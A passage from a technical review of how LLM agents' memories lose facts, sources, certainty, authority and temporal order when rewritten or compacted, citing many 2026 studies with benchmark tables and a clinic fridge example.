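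One experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model received the correct solutions, wrote lessons from them, and then attempted the same puzzles with the lessons in its context. When it updated its memory after each puzzle, it failed 46% of the puzzles it had previously solved. In the round-by-round results, accuracy fell to 52.6%, or 10 of 19, by the tenth round. When it wrote the memory from all 19 solutions in one update, accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory this way. Since every solution was correct, bad source material can't explain the failures.

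The result was less dramatic over ten runs, with accuracy averaging 70.0% with the single update and 55.8% with an update after each puzzle. The single update still did better, but it no longer matched the perfect score without memory.

Part of the apparent damage probably comes from how Zhang and colleagues chose the puzzles. They later took all 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory in at least half of ten runs, on which it averaged 58.5% accuracy. If the model reliably solved the original 19, its average over the 33 would have been at least 79%. So some of the original successes must have been lucky, and accuracy would have fallen on a second attempt even without memory.

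The larger set gives a better estimate of the harm. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles, and 38.5% after ten. The first drop is within the normal variation between runs, but results on individual puzzles had already changed. After one pass, GPT-5.4 failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs, although it had solved each of them at least half the time without memory. It must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time, more reliably than before. The lessons evidently helped the model with some puzzles and consistently misled it on others.

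To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues fed GPT-5.4 the same 400 solved puzzles one at a time and changed only what it could do to its memory. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles of the same types:

| What the memory contained | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original solutions, as code | 76.6% |
| Original solutions, in ordinary language | 70.4% |
| Lessons, added without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
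| Lessons, with adding and deleting allowed | 64.0% |
| Lessons, with only adding allowed | 50.0% |
| Lessons, with adding, deleting and editing allowed | 43.2% |
| Nothing | 38.6% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between 76.6% and 70.0% to information lost when the model first turns a solution into a lesson. But the original solutions in ordinary language scored almost the same as the lessons the model wrote without seeing earlier ones, so the gap could equally come from replacing code with prose. The larger losses occurred when the model could see its earlier lessons while writing new ones, and when it could edit them.

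The paper identifies editing as the most damaging step. The table supports this when the comparison is with adding and deleting, since allowing edits lowered the score by about 21 points. Compared with adding alone, it lowered the score by only 7. The results for the three restricted versions also seem to come from single runs, in which each puzzle is worth two points. When the model received eight solutions at a time instead of one, hiding the earlier lessons no longer helped. It also produced nearly five times as many entries, which eventually overflowed the context window.

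In another control, filling the prompt with up to 790,000 tokens of irrelevant puzzles lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so a long prompt isn't the main problem. With the ordinary method, accuracy after 400 solutions was 59.0% when the model updated its memory after every 32 solutions, compared with 43.2% when it updated after each one. A larger batch lets the model see which puzzles belong together before it writes a general rule.

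The faulty lessons resemble the overgeneralized summaries of medical papers. The model merged lessons from different types of puzzle, or dropped the conditions for applying a lesson. In a simulated online shop, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now". Removing that procedure improved the agent's success rate.

The decline also occurred in other models. Zhang and colleagues let four others manage their own memories, which they could freely inspect and revise. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, still above its 40% without memory.

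### When the facts are still available

In the experiments described so far, an agent couldn't look up what its summary had lost. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps where the agent can repeat an earlier request and get the same data again. Any harm from compaction there must therefore come from more than the permanent loss of facts.

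Compaction still made the agent less reliable. On 168 test tasks, the model MiniMax-M3 completed 85.7% with its full history and 71.4% in a 4,096-token window with the summarization prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The share of tasks it completed in both of two runs fell further, from 77.4% to 59.5%, while the share it completed at least once fell from 94.0% to 83.3%. Many tasks went from being solved in both runs to being solved in only one.

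To see how compaction changed the agent's behavior, Min and colleagues stopped it at the same decision with different versions of its history and sampled 24 possible next actions from each. They compared the results using total variation distance,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a under two versions of the history. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two versions never lead to the same action. After a correction for sampling noise, the distance from the full history was 0.149 when the agent had an older summary plus the recent events word for word. It was 0.233 when the summary had absorbed those events, and 0.289 when they were missing altogether. By this measure, the new summary preserved only about 40% of the influence that the recent events had on the next action.

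The agent also lost track of whether it had finished. At decisions where the task should have ended, and with a window of about 2,000 tokens, it stopped in 44.6% of samples when working from a summary. It stopped in 66.6% with the full history and in 77.2% with only the most recent text, unsummarized. Immediately after compaction, it also made more calls that the apps rejected, and then repeated requests it had already made.

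A list of completed steps may be accurate but not show clearly which step came last or what remains to be done. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate missing information from information that the agent failed to use. The problem may therefore be partly that the agent fails to use information in the summary, and that the summary's form makes this more likely.

### Where repeated rewriting did little harm

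Min and colleagues greatly reduced the damage by changing the summarization prompt. At 12 compaction points, they generated several candidate summaries and let the agent continue from each. They favored summaries that led to fewer rejected or repeated actions, then had an LLM revise the prompt to produce more like them. The revised prompt raised MiniMax-M3's score from 71.4% to 77.1%.

The same prompt worked even better with another model, Kimi K2.7 Code, which completed 46.1% of tasks with OpenClaw's prompt, 84.5% with the revised one, and 82.7% with the full history. The 1.8-point lead over the full history is too small to show that summaries are better than the original text, but the 38-point gap between the prompts shows that much of the damage from summarizing was avoidable. The agent could still get any missing data from the apps, though, so the result may not carry over to a conversation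 it can't revisit.

Memories that nobody can look up elsewhere also survived well in some cases. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, simulated 50 sessions of work in areas such as research, software and personal planning, about 122,000 tokens in all. They planted facts along the way and measured the share missing from the memory at the end:

| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
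|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the agent manages itself | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| Repeated summaries | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
| Repeated consolidation | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |
| Mem0's extracted facts | 10% | 8% | 14% | 24% |
| Verbatim text with embedding search | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent running Haiku 5.5 kept its own notes for 50 sessions and lost only 1% of the facts. The same model lost 60% when the system had it write summaries, so the difference must come from the instructions, the amount of space or how the notes are updated. Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the difference between memory systems to how much text each system keeps. They also found that every model they tested lost facts when memory was tightly limited.

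A newer model can lose more facts than its predecessor. Haiku 5.5 lost far more than Haiku 4.5 when writing summaries or consolidating, but far fewer when managing its own notes. This matters when a company upgrades the model behind an existing memory. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 and compared the result with a run that kept the original. A consolidated memory that Haiku 4.5 had maintained lost an additional 64% of its stored facts, while the verbatim store lost nothing.

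## Do the source of a claim and its degree of certainty survive?

A count of the facts left in a memory, like the one Zhu and colleagues made, treats "fridge A is at 4 °C" as retained even if nothing connects it to a nurse who hadn't checked. A rewritten memory can keep a fact and still lose any of four other things:

| Property | In the clinic's record | Rewritten memory that loses it |
|---|---|---|
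| Source: who said it | A nurse reported 4 °C. | Fridge A may be at 4 °C, but nobody has checked. |
| Certainty: how sure they were | The nurse hadn't checked. | According to a nurse, fridge A is at 4 °C. |
| Support: how many independent sources agree | The nurse and the technician both gave 4 °C. | A technician found that fridge A was at 4 °C. |
| Authority: what it entitles the agent to do | The manager ordered the agent to move nothing back. | The stock should stay in fridge B. |

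These properties can vary independently. The technician was sure about the temperature, but that certainty doesn't entitle the agent to move stock against the manager's order. The last memory in the table could equally be a passing suggestion from anyone at the clinic, which an agent might reasonably overrule.

A claim's support depends on how many independent sources it has, not how often it is mentioned. If two people each misread a thermometer 10% of the time, independently, both are wrong only 1% of the time. If the second person repeats the first person's reading, both are wrong 10% of the time. An agent that copies a nurse's guess into three notes still has only one source for it.

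*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' decisions, also separates what influenced a decision from what supports it. The 9 °C reading caused the agent to move the stock, but the reading no longer supported the move once the technician had found the fault.

### Casual remarks stored as facts

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested an agent that controls access to a company's resources and can grant a request, deny it or refer it to a person. Early in each session, a user mentions that a colleague called Alice has become an admin, and the conversation moves on. By the time Alice makes her requests, she has only a viewer's clearance. Two products that extract facts, Mem0 and LangMem, processed the sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided the requests from what they had stored.

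When the same session included the news that Alice had lost the promotion, Mem0 and LangMem both recorded the change, and the agent did not wrongly grant any of 16 requests. Without that news, it wrongly granted 11 of 16 (69%) with Mem0 and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem. Mem0 recorded that Alice "was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". LangMem's entry kept the phrase "last week", which soon becomes misleading unless the entry also has a date.

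Rewriting can't be the whole cause, because a verbatim store would have held the same outdated remark and would also have lacked any correction that never reached it. Kwon reports this test only for the two products.

In another test, both products turned each of five casual remarks into a flat statement, typically with a date, while a verbatim store kept the original wording. Kwon calls the remarks hedged, but the ones Kwon prints express no doubt ("Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday"). The main measure counted an entry as altered if it stated Alice's clearance without naming a source, which favored the verbatim store because it puts "user:" before each message. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the products drop sources than that they drop expressions of doubt.

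Other tests did use doubtful wording. When Kwon gave Zep remarks about twelve people, Zep never stored "probably an admin" as a flat fact, but it did so with "rumor has it" for 11 of the 12. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) gave Mem0 ten pieces of hearsay. Mem0 stored eight, and an automatic checker flagged five of those. The checker also mistakenly flagged one of five confident statements. Mem0 turned one rumor, that Alice had admin access after a reorganization, into a statement that she had received it around late July or early August 2026, a date that was not in the original.

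How often faulty memories lose a claim's source or degree of certainty depends on the material. Kwon examined 20 faulty memories from conversations written to contain hearsay, and 11 of them had lost a doubt, a source, a negation or a limit on the claim. Among 29 faulty memories from business emails, only 2 had lost any of these. The other 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. For example, one memory said that two people worked together in logistics, when the email only contained a question addressed to them. Kwon labelled the memories alone and, on a second pass, gave the same label 70% of the time.

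LLM judges often miss it when compression removes a doubt from a record. Of 20 memories that Kwon considered misleading, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 6 and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 10. Their explanations for passing the rest correctly mentioned that the core fact had survived.

Rewriting a record removes its expressions of doubt, but embedding it preserves them. Kwon found that a simple classifier could perfectly separate hedged from confident claims using only their embeddings. Similarity search doesn't separate them, since "probably an admin" was about as close to the confident claim (cosine similarity 0.91) as a confident paraphrase was (0.90).

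### What models do with doubts and sources

Kwon tested how models use a memory by skipping storage and putting the false claim about Alice directly in the prompt. The table shows the share of 72 requests that each model wrongly granted. The rate was 81% whenever a model fully accepted the claim.

| Wording of the memory | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
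| Alice is an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| A user states that she is | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The system of record says that she is | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| She is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumor has it that she is | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| A user thinks that she is | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded as an admin, but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

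Kwon concludes that the models respond to confident wording and not to the source. The figures for certainty are convincing, but the test of sources is weaker because accepting a claim from either source is not clearly a mistake. A company's system of record deserves trust, and a user's statement may too.

Some expressions of doubt had little effect. When the claim was qualified with "reportedly", four of the five models granted as many requests as when it was stated flatly. In 18 of its 19 explanations for granting a request, Sonnet acknowledged that the claim had a weak basis. This is a use failure, because the model's explanations identified the problem but it did not act on it. Stronger models may do better. Across three kinds of hearsay wording, GPT-5.4 wrongly granted 5% of requests, compared with 27% to 54% for the five models in the table.

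Adding a note to a confident statement helped some models more than others. In a similar access test, a note that the clearance was unverified cut wrong grants from 77% to 18% for Sonnet and to 33% for Haiku, but only to 71% for Llama, and it changed nothing for GPT-4o mini or Qwen. When the memory was correct, the note also led Sonnet to refer 42% of requests to a person unnecessarily, and Haiku 74%. Telling the models outright not to trust the memory prevented every wrong grant, but only because they then referred every request to a person.

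A second source worked much better. When three of the models could also see a staff directory that listed Alice as a viewer, they decided every request correctly. The directory was always right, though, so the test doesn't cover cases where both sources might be out of date.

These scenarios are all constructed, and there are few of them. The 69% and 75% figures come from four sessions with four requests each, and Kwon acknowledges that the percentages apply only to those scenarios and can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs in real use.

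Sources do affect which claim a model favors when it has two to compare. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event. All 13 favored a table with a named source over one without, and 11 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. An agent that saw both the nurse's guess and the technician's finding might therefore choose well if the record still named both sources, but it can't make that comparison if it has only the nurse's message.

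### Wording that survives a rewrite

A better extraction prompt can preserve much of the uncertainty in the original claims. Kwon told the extractor to keep any hedge, attribution or sign that a claim was unverified. When the claim was hearsay, the agent's wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and its referrals to a person rose from 35% to 70%. The agent still acted correctly on every confident statement, so the prompt didn't make everything sound doubtful.

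The format of the doubt matters too. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two ways. One put the source and certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them in labelled fields, roughly like this for the nurse's message:

- Claim: fridge A is at 4 °C
- Source: nurse
- Certainty: unverified

A model then compressed each note, along with seven unrelated ones, into 25 words or fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt or source 30.3% of the time with fields and 14.4% with brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 56.1% with fields and 40.8% with brackets. A repeat with Haiku on 60 new claims, with the prediction published in advance, found almost the same gap (28.6% against 13.1%). Padding the bracketed version with extra words didn't help.

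Even with fields, Haiku lost the doubt or the whole claim about 70% of the time. These limits were extremely tight, though, and Kwon found only a small effect at looser ones. Full sentences such as "This came from a nurse. It is unverified." did about as well as the fields, but a program can easily check whether a field is empty. The fields did worst when sources disagreed, because a single source field can't hold both the nurse and the sensor.

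### Authority collapse

Certainty and authority need separate tests, because a claim can be true without authorizing an action. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call it authority collapse when rewriting keeps a claim but erases the limits its source placed on its use. For example, a supplier's email might suggest that a clinic "return the stock to fridge A". If the memory keeps only the quoted words, the agent can't tell whether the manager has lifted the order.

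The benchmark has 350 pairs of histories, built from 50 customer-service conversations and seven kinds of unauthorized source. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task. In one, the user states the claim directly. In the other, the claim appears only in an unauthorized source, such as a third-party report or a suggestion from the assistant, and the user never adopts it. The right action in the first history is therefore forbidden in the second.

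Zhan and colleagues tested seven models with each of seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from real products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unauthorized claim gained authority when the model wrote it to memory. In the remaining combination, the model omitted all 350 unauthorized claims.

Averaged over all combinations, 17.8% of the unauthorized claims gained authority, 8.2% kept their proper status, and 74.0% never entered the memory. So when a model stored such a claim, it gave the claim authority it lacked about two-thirds of the time. With GPT-5.5, only 5.2% of all unauthorized claims gained authority, mainly because it stored only 11.2% of them.

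The models left out some claims, so the share that gained authority greatly understated the problem. That share rose from 21.6% to 55.8% when the instructions required the model to keep the claim. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim cut the share to 9.9% without reducing the number of claims stored.

The next test supplied the memory directly and measured what seven models did with it:

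| What the model saw | Unauthorized actions | Authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both source and label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The two rates in the first row are nearly equal because the memory was the same in both cases, so the model could not tell them apart. The general warning made models less willing to act at all. Naming the source helped only a little, while the label prevented most unauthorized actions without reducing useful work. GPT-5.4 mini was an exception, with a 33.1% rate of unauthorized actions even with the label.

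Finally, Zhan and colleagues tested the whole process. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and acted on them. Qwen3.7-Max identified the message behind each memory so that a fixed rule could assign a label. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and completed tasks went from 139 to 140. The labels couldn't restore claims that Gemini had never stored, which is partly why completion stayed at 40%.

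The fixed rule gives full authority to anything a user says, less to the assistant, and least to tool output. This suits a service with one customer but not the clinic, where the nurse and the manager are both users. The nurse's suggestion to move the stock back would get the same label as the manager's order. The clinic would need labels that depend on who the person is and what that person is allowed to decide.

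### Keeping evidence and claims apart

A memory can also keep the evidence for a claim next to it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, do this in a system called MEMIR, which stores three kinds of item:

- Evidence is text copied word for word from the conversation.
- Cues are names, dates and topics that help a search find things.
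- Claims are statements that an LLM writes from the evidence, and only these count as facts.

Every cue and claim must link to at least one piece of evidence. A search can match any kind of item, but a match counts only if it leads to a claim. The answering model then receives the claim with its evidence, which would include the nurse's doubt, without having to look up the original message. But as with Zep's links, the evidence may not justify the claim.

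On BEAM-100K, a benchmark of 400 questions about long conversations, MEMIR averaged 48.3 points out of 100, and the next best of five other memory systems averaged 40.7. MEMIR scored 32.3 on resolving contradictions, against 20.6 for the next best, and 37.5 on declining to answer when the information was missing, against 25.0. On LoCoMo, with GPT-4.1 mini, it led on questions about time (84.6% against 80.7%) but trailed on those labelled multi-hop (70.2% against 74.8%).

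These scores are only indirect evidence about provenance. Neither benchmark has a category for who made a claim or how sure they were, and MEMIR also uses a more elaborate search than a simple store, with a reranking model and an LLM that selects the final items. Jin and colleagues report that MEMIR performed worse when they removed the claims or the links, which suggests that the structure helps. They didn't compare MEMIR with a plain search over verbatim text on BEAM-100K.

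### Lost support counts

Support is the easiest of the four properties to lose unnoticed, because the text of the memory can stay exactly the same. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in software that IBM uses in its agent products. After each task, an agent writes one to three short lessons. A later step merges equivalent lessons into guidelines and records how many lessons each guideline came from. In one run, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, 144 of which each came from a single lesson.

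The software uses these counts to choose guidelines. Its retrieval mode always gives the agent those with a count of at least three, then adds others that suit the task. An early version of the merging step rebuilt each guideline's data from a fixed list of fields that didn't include the count, so it silently deleted the count, along with a tag that another team needed. A separate bug counted a lesson twice if the LLM listed it twice in one merge.

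The remedy was a rule that the software now enforces. If guideline i has a count of sᵢ and there are N original lessons, then

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ = N.

The merging step reports the total before and after, and an automatic test checks it. Any lesson the LLM leaves out passes through unchanged. These checks catch missing and double-counted lessons, but they don't detect when the LLM has merged lessons that differ.

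A high count doesn't make a guideline correct either. One well-supported guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task that it had passed without memory. Jayaram and colleagues had to correct the guideline by hand. The lessons they counted also aren't fully independent, because the same model wrote them all and could make the same mistake in each.

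Models also count sources badly on their own. When Schuster and colleagues showed the less trusted table twice, attributed both times to the same social media user, all 13 models switched to favoring it over the government's table. Attributing the two copies to different users had about the same effect. But when a single table listed both users, the models still preferred the government's table, so they were evidently responding to repeated text rather than the number of sources. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%.

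These were multiple-choice tests of older open models that answered without reasoning first. Still, they give a reason to merge duplicates before a model reads them, as long as the merged entry lists its sources. If the duplicates stay separate, the clinic's agent might give more weight to three copies of the nurse's guess than to one report from the technician.

### When models ignore provenance

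Keeping a claim's source in the text is not enough, since models in the authority benchmark still took the forbidden action 40.5% of the time when they could read where the claim came from. But if the memory has a field for authority, ordinary software can check it and block any action it doesn't permit, whatever the model decides. This works only if the field survives every rewrite, so provenance is worth keeping even though models tend to ignore it.

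The stored provenance also has to be correct. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested models that checked new memories before storing them. The history supported 313 of the 391 memories in the test, but some of these valid memories had incomplete citations. A Qwen model accepted 82.1% of the valid memories with incomplete citations when it saw only the citations, and 93.8% when it saw more of the history. Seeing more of the history barely helped it reject unsupported memories, of which it accepted 80.8%, compared with 84.6% from citations alone. A link to the record therefore helps in finding the evidence, but a model's approval of the link is weak protection against a false claim.

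Provenance also helps an agent decide what to check before acting. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) treats this as a choice among checks that differ in effort and reliability, and it lets the agent decline to act, since some claims can't be checked. The nurse's message is easy to check because someone can read the thermometer, but the agent will ask for a reading only if its memory still shows that nobody has taken one.

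## Do time and causal order survive?

A claim's provenance includes when someone made it, and many memory systems store at least that date. But the date is only one of five things that a record can preserve about time and cause:

| Property | Question about the clinic | Answer from the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When did the agent move the stock? | 5 March |
| Sequence | Did the sensor read 9 °C before or after the move? | Before |
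| Duration | How long did the false reading go uncorrected? | Four days |
| Likely persistence | Is fridge B the stock's permanent place? | Probably not, since the manager said "until told" |
| Cause | Why did the agent move the stock? | Because of the 9 °C reading |

An agent can work out sequence and duration from exact timestamps, but not likely persistence or cause. Suppose its memory contains these entries:

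- 2 March: a nurse thinks fridge A is at 4 °C but hasn't checked.
- 5 March: the sensor in fridge A reads 9 °C.
- 5 March: the agent moves the stock to fridge B.
- 9 March: a technician finds that the sensor is faulty.
- 9 March: the manager tells the agent to move nothing back until told.

Every date is correct, but no entry gives the reason for the move. Although a reader would probably guess it, the same entries would also fit a history in which the agent emptied fridge A for cleaning and the sensor happened to fail that day. In that case, the technician's finding would have no bearing on whether the stock could go back. Two of the entries also share a date, so a memory that stores only days doesn't show whether the reading came before the move, as it must have if it was the reason.

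*Put the World Back* (2026), a paper on how LLMs reason about data collected over time, points out that a list in the right order but without dates doesn't show whether a lag was an hour or a week. Such a list also makes simultaneous events look sequential. The lag matters for judging cause, because a reading taken an hour before the move is a more plausible reason for it than one taken a week before.

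### Dates and sequence

Kyrkewood found that ordinary summaries lose most dates. They can also lose durations, such as the ten minutes Caroline spoke at her support group. On questions about when something happened, these summaries scored only about 2 points higher than cutting off most of the older text, though they scored far higher on questions about other facts.

A system can also lose dates after extracting the facts. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory*, had an LLM repeatedly diagnose and rewrite the program that ran an agent's memory. One version dropped the date of each session when it indexed the memories. The answering model then couldn't reliably distinguish when an event happened from when someone mentioned it. The LLM fixed this by storing the session date with every memory.

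Even when records are dated correctly, the order in which a system processes them can determine which ones it keeps. In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a compactor that groups similar records and keeps only the last to arrive in each group. They ran it on the same dated records in the original order and in reverse, and the two memories shared almost no records. For 33 questions, processing the records in one of the orders removed a record that supported the right answer. Accuracy on these questions was 21% without that record, 88% when they put it back, and 28% when they added an irrelevant record instead.

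This compactor was designed to expose the problem, so the result doesn't indicate how often it happens in real products. But records sometimes arrive late. If the clinic's sensor uploaded its log on 10 March, a compactor like this could keep the 9 °C reading, correctly dated, and discard the technician's finding from 9 March.

Other researchers have built sequence into the structure of the memory. In *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory*, Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) store a conversation as a tree, with single messages at the bottom and LLM summaries above them, each covering an unbroken stretch of conversation. This tree scored higher on all three benchmarks than one that groups similar messages from any point in the history, but only by 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points.

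Liu and colleagues also swapped 30% of the pairs of turns before building the trees. Accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points with the ordered tree and by 2 to 5 points with the tree that ignores order, which left the ordered tree less accurate than the other. This shows that the ordered tree depends on receiving messages in the right order, but it doesn't measure how much order helps.

Explicit links between consecutive events can help an agent find what happened around a given moment. A search for "why is the stock in fridge B?" may find the move but miss the sensor reading, which doesn't mention the stock. If each event were linked to the next, the search could step back from the move to the reading. *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Logan, 2026) compares a memory with such links to an embedding search that favors recent entries. For one query, about what else was happening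 when the user saw a deer, the linked memory also returned the user's fall on the sidewalk, while the embedding search returned only the deer.

The linked memory won 13 of the 14 trials that had a clear winner. But the test had only 30 questions about ten short episodes, and both systems failed on 47% of the questions. Logan's system also strengthens memories when the agent uses them and spreads each search across related entries, so the links may not explain the whole advantage.

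Once an agent has found the right events, the order in which it reads them may affect its answer. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6 Luna correctly identified which of two events came first 43.6% of the time when they appeared in chronological order in a story and 28.2% when they appeared in reverse. The other three models showed a similar drop. The drop occurred mostly when the question also listed the later event first, so the story's order may not be the only cause. Memories ranked by similarity often reach the model out of order, which is another reason to include their dates.

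### Facts that may not last

People often indicate how long a fact will hold through grammar alone. "We are keeping the stock in fridge B" suggests a temporary arrangement, while "we keep the stock in fridge B" suggests a permanent one. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, tested whether this difference survives when a model writes a memory. Their benchmark, LAPSE, pairs conversations that are identical except that one states a fact in the progressive ("I am working at Corvida") and the other in the simple present ("I work at Corvida").

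In the main test, three models wrote notes on 381 usable pairs. In 210 of them (55%), the model changed the progressive statement to the simple present, such as "The user works at Corvida", and left the matching statement in the simple present. The reverse never happened. The rate was 68% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 55% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42% for GLM-5.2. Eight other models showed the same one-way pattern.

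The absence of reversals may only reflect the usual style of notes about users, which is the third-person simple present. Panthi and colleagues acknowledge that applying this style to every statement would produce the same pattern. The result shows that the cue disappears, but not that the models misjudged how long the facts would last. When asked directly, nearly all the models said it would be unsafe to assume that a fact from eight months earlier still held, whichever form the user had used.

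The rates also varied greatly with the subject. DeepSeek flattened all 16 progressive statements about where someone was staying, while GPT-5.6 Luna flattened none. On real statements from chat logs and existing benchmarks, each of the three models flattened 5 to 9 of the 27 to 29 present progressives that had no other time cue, well below the rates on LAPSE's invented statements.

Three existing memory systems also flattened progressive statements when DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote their notes: Mem0 flattened 49 of 128 (38%), Graphiti 47 of 95 (49%), and Letta 62 of 90 (69%). In 40 of Graphiti's 47 cases, the stored fact matched the one from the corresponding simple-present statement character for character, so no later model could tell from the fact alone which statement had produced it.

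How much is lost depends on the model that writes the notes as well as on the product. With Gemini 3 Flash writing the notes, Mem0 flattened only 15 of the 128 statements and kept more explicit cues. Mem0 removed "at the moment" from 104 of 128 notes with DeepSeek, usually leaving just a date, but from only one with Gemini.

Panthi and colleagues tried telling the writers to preserve the speaker's tense and aspect (the grammatical difference between "works" and "is working"). The same instruction told them to convert relative times into dates and never to add words like "currently". The table shows the share of progressive statements that each model flattened:

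| Writer | Ordinary instruction | Told to preserve tense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.0% | 52.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 56.7% | 46.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.6% | 38.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 59.4% | 100% |

A developer who adds such an instruction would therefore need to check the notes that the chosen model actually writes.

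### Whether the verb changes what an agent does

Losing the progressive matters only if a later model would have used it. Three models rated, from 0 to 100, how likely notes from eight months earlier were to still be true. They rated progressive notes 16 to 32 points lower. Panthi and colleagues then took progressive notes written by Mem0 and put the verb in the simple present, changing nothing else. Ratings rose by 18 to 37 points, so the verb form itself affected the ratings.

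The effect on actions was much less consistent. In another test, a model received a note and a request, and could either complete the request with the stored fact or first ask the user to confirm it. Panthi and colleagues chose the age of the notes separately for each model, to avoid ages at which it would always act or always ask. These are the shares of 291 cases in which each model acted without asking:

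| Model and age of the note | Simple present | Progressive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, 8 months | 64% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 1 month | 46% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 1 month | 53% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.6, 3 months | 58% | 66% |

The DeepSeek difference was not statistically significant, and Kimi, which Panthi and colleagues added after the main test, showed a difference in the opposite direction. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note that was at least a month old, and Gemma 4 31B never asked, so the wording made no difference for those three. The test didn't measure whether acting without asking led to mistakes.

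Keeping the user's own words preserved the cue better than the instruction did. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 120 facts both as free text and as records with a field for the original wording. In free text, it dropped the progressive from 99 of the 120 progressive statements, while every record kept the user's words. When GLM-5.2 read the free-text notes, it was about as likely to act without asking when the user had used the progressive as when they had used the simple present. When it read the records, it acted without asking only for the simple present in 113 pairs and only for the progressive in 18.

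Extra fields can also mislead. When Panthi and colleagues displayed Graphiti's empty end date as "valid until: not set", every model became more confident that the progressive facts still held. The models seem to have treated the empty field as a sign that the facts were permanent, when it means only that nobody gave an end date.

A memory system could instead estimate how long each fact will last. Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, have an LLM do this when it stores a memory. The memory's usefulness then declines with age according to

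U = V · exp(−π t / τ),

where V is its initial value, t its age, τ the period over which the LLM expects it to be useful, and π a number from 0 to 1 for how perishable it is. After a time τ, a stable fact with π = 0.05 keeps 95% of its value, and a passing detail with π = 0.9 keeps 41%.

With a small model, this system scored 2.7 points higher than Mem0 on questions about sequences of events. The advantage shrank with stronger models, and the system was worse than others at consolidating facts. In Bhandari and colleagues' benchmark, the decay formula helped the system handle unfamiliar time gaps, but removing it didn't make the system worse at detecting outdated facts.

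### Whether memories keep causes

Most research on causal order tests whether a model can find or reason about causes, not whether compression removes them from a record. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing compression. It uses records of agents browsing the web, fixing software, querying databases and playing games, where each action changes what the agent can do next. People wrote 2,496 questions about these records. Some are about timing and sequence, and others are about what an action required or which earlier state a later one depended on.

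The same model, Qwen3-32B, answered from different kinds of memory:

| What the model worked from | Causal questions | Timing and sequence |
|---|---|---|
| AMA-Agent, Zhao and colleagues' own system | 61.5% | 62.4% |
| The full history | 51.8% | 61.5% |
| Verbatim text, searched by embedding | 49.7% | 48.4% |
| Verbatim text, searched by keyword | 42.6% | 33.0% |
| GraphRAG | 39.1% | 30.8% |
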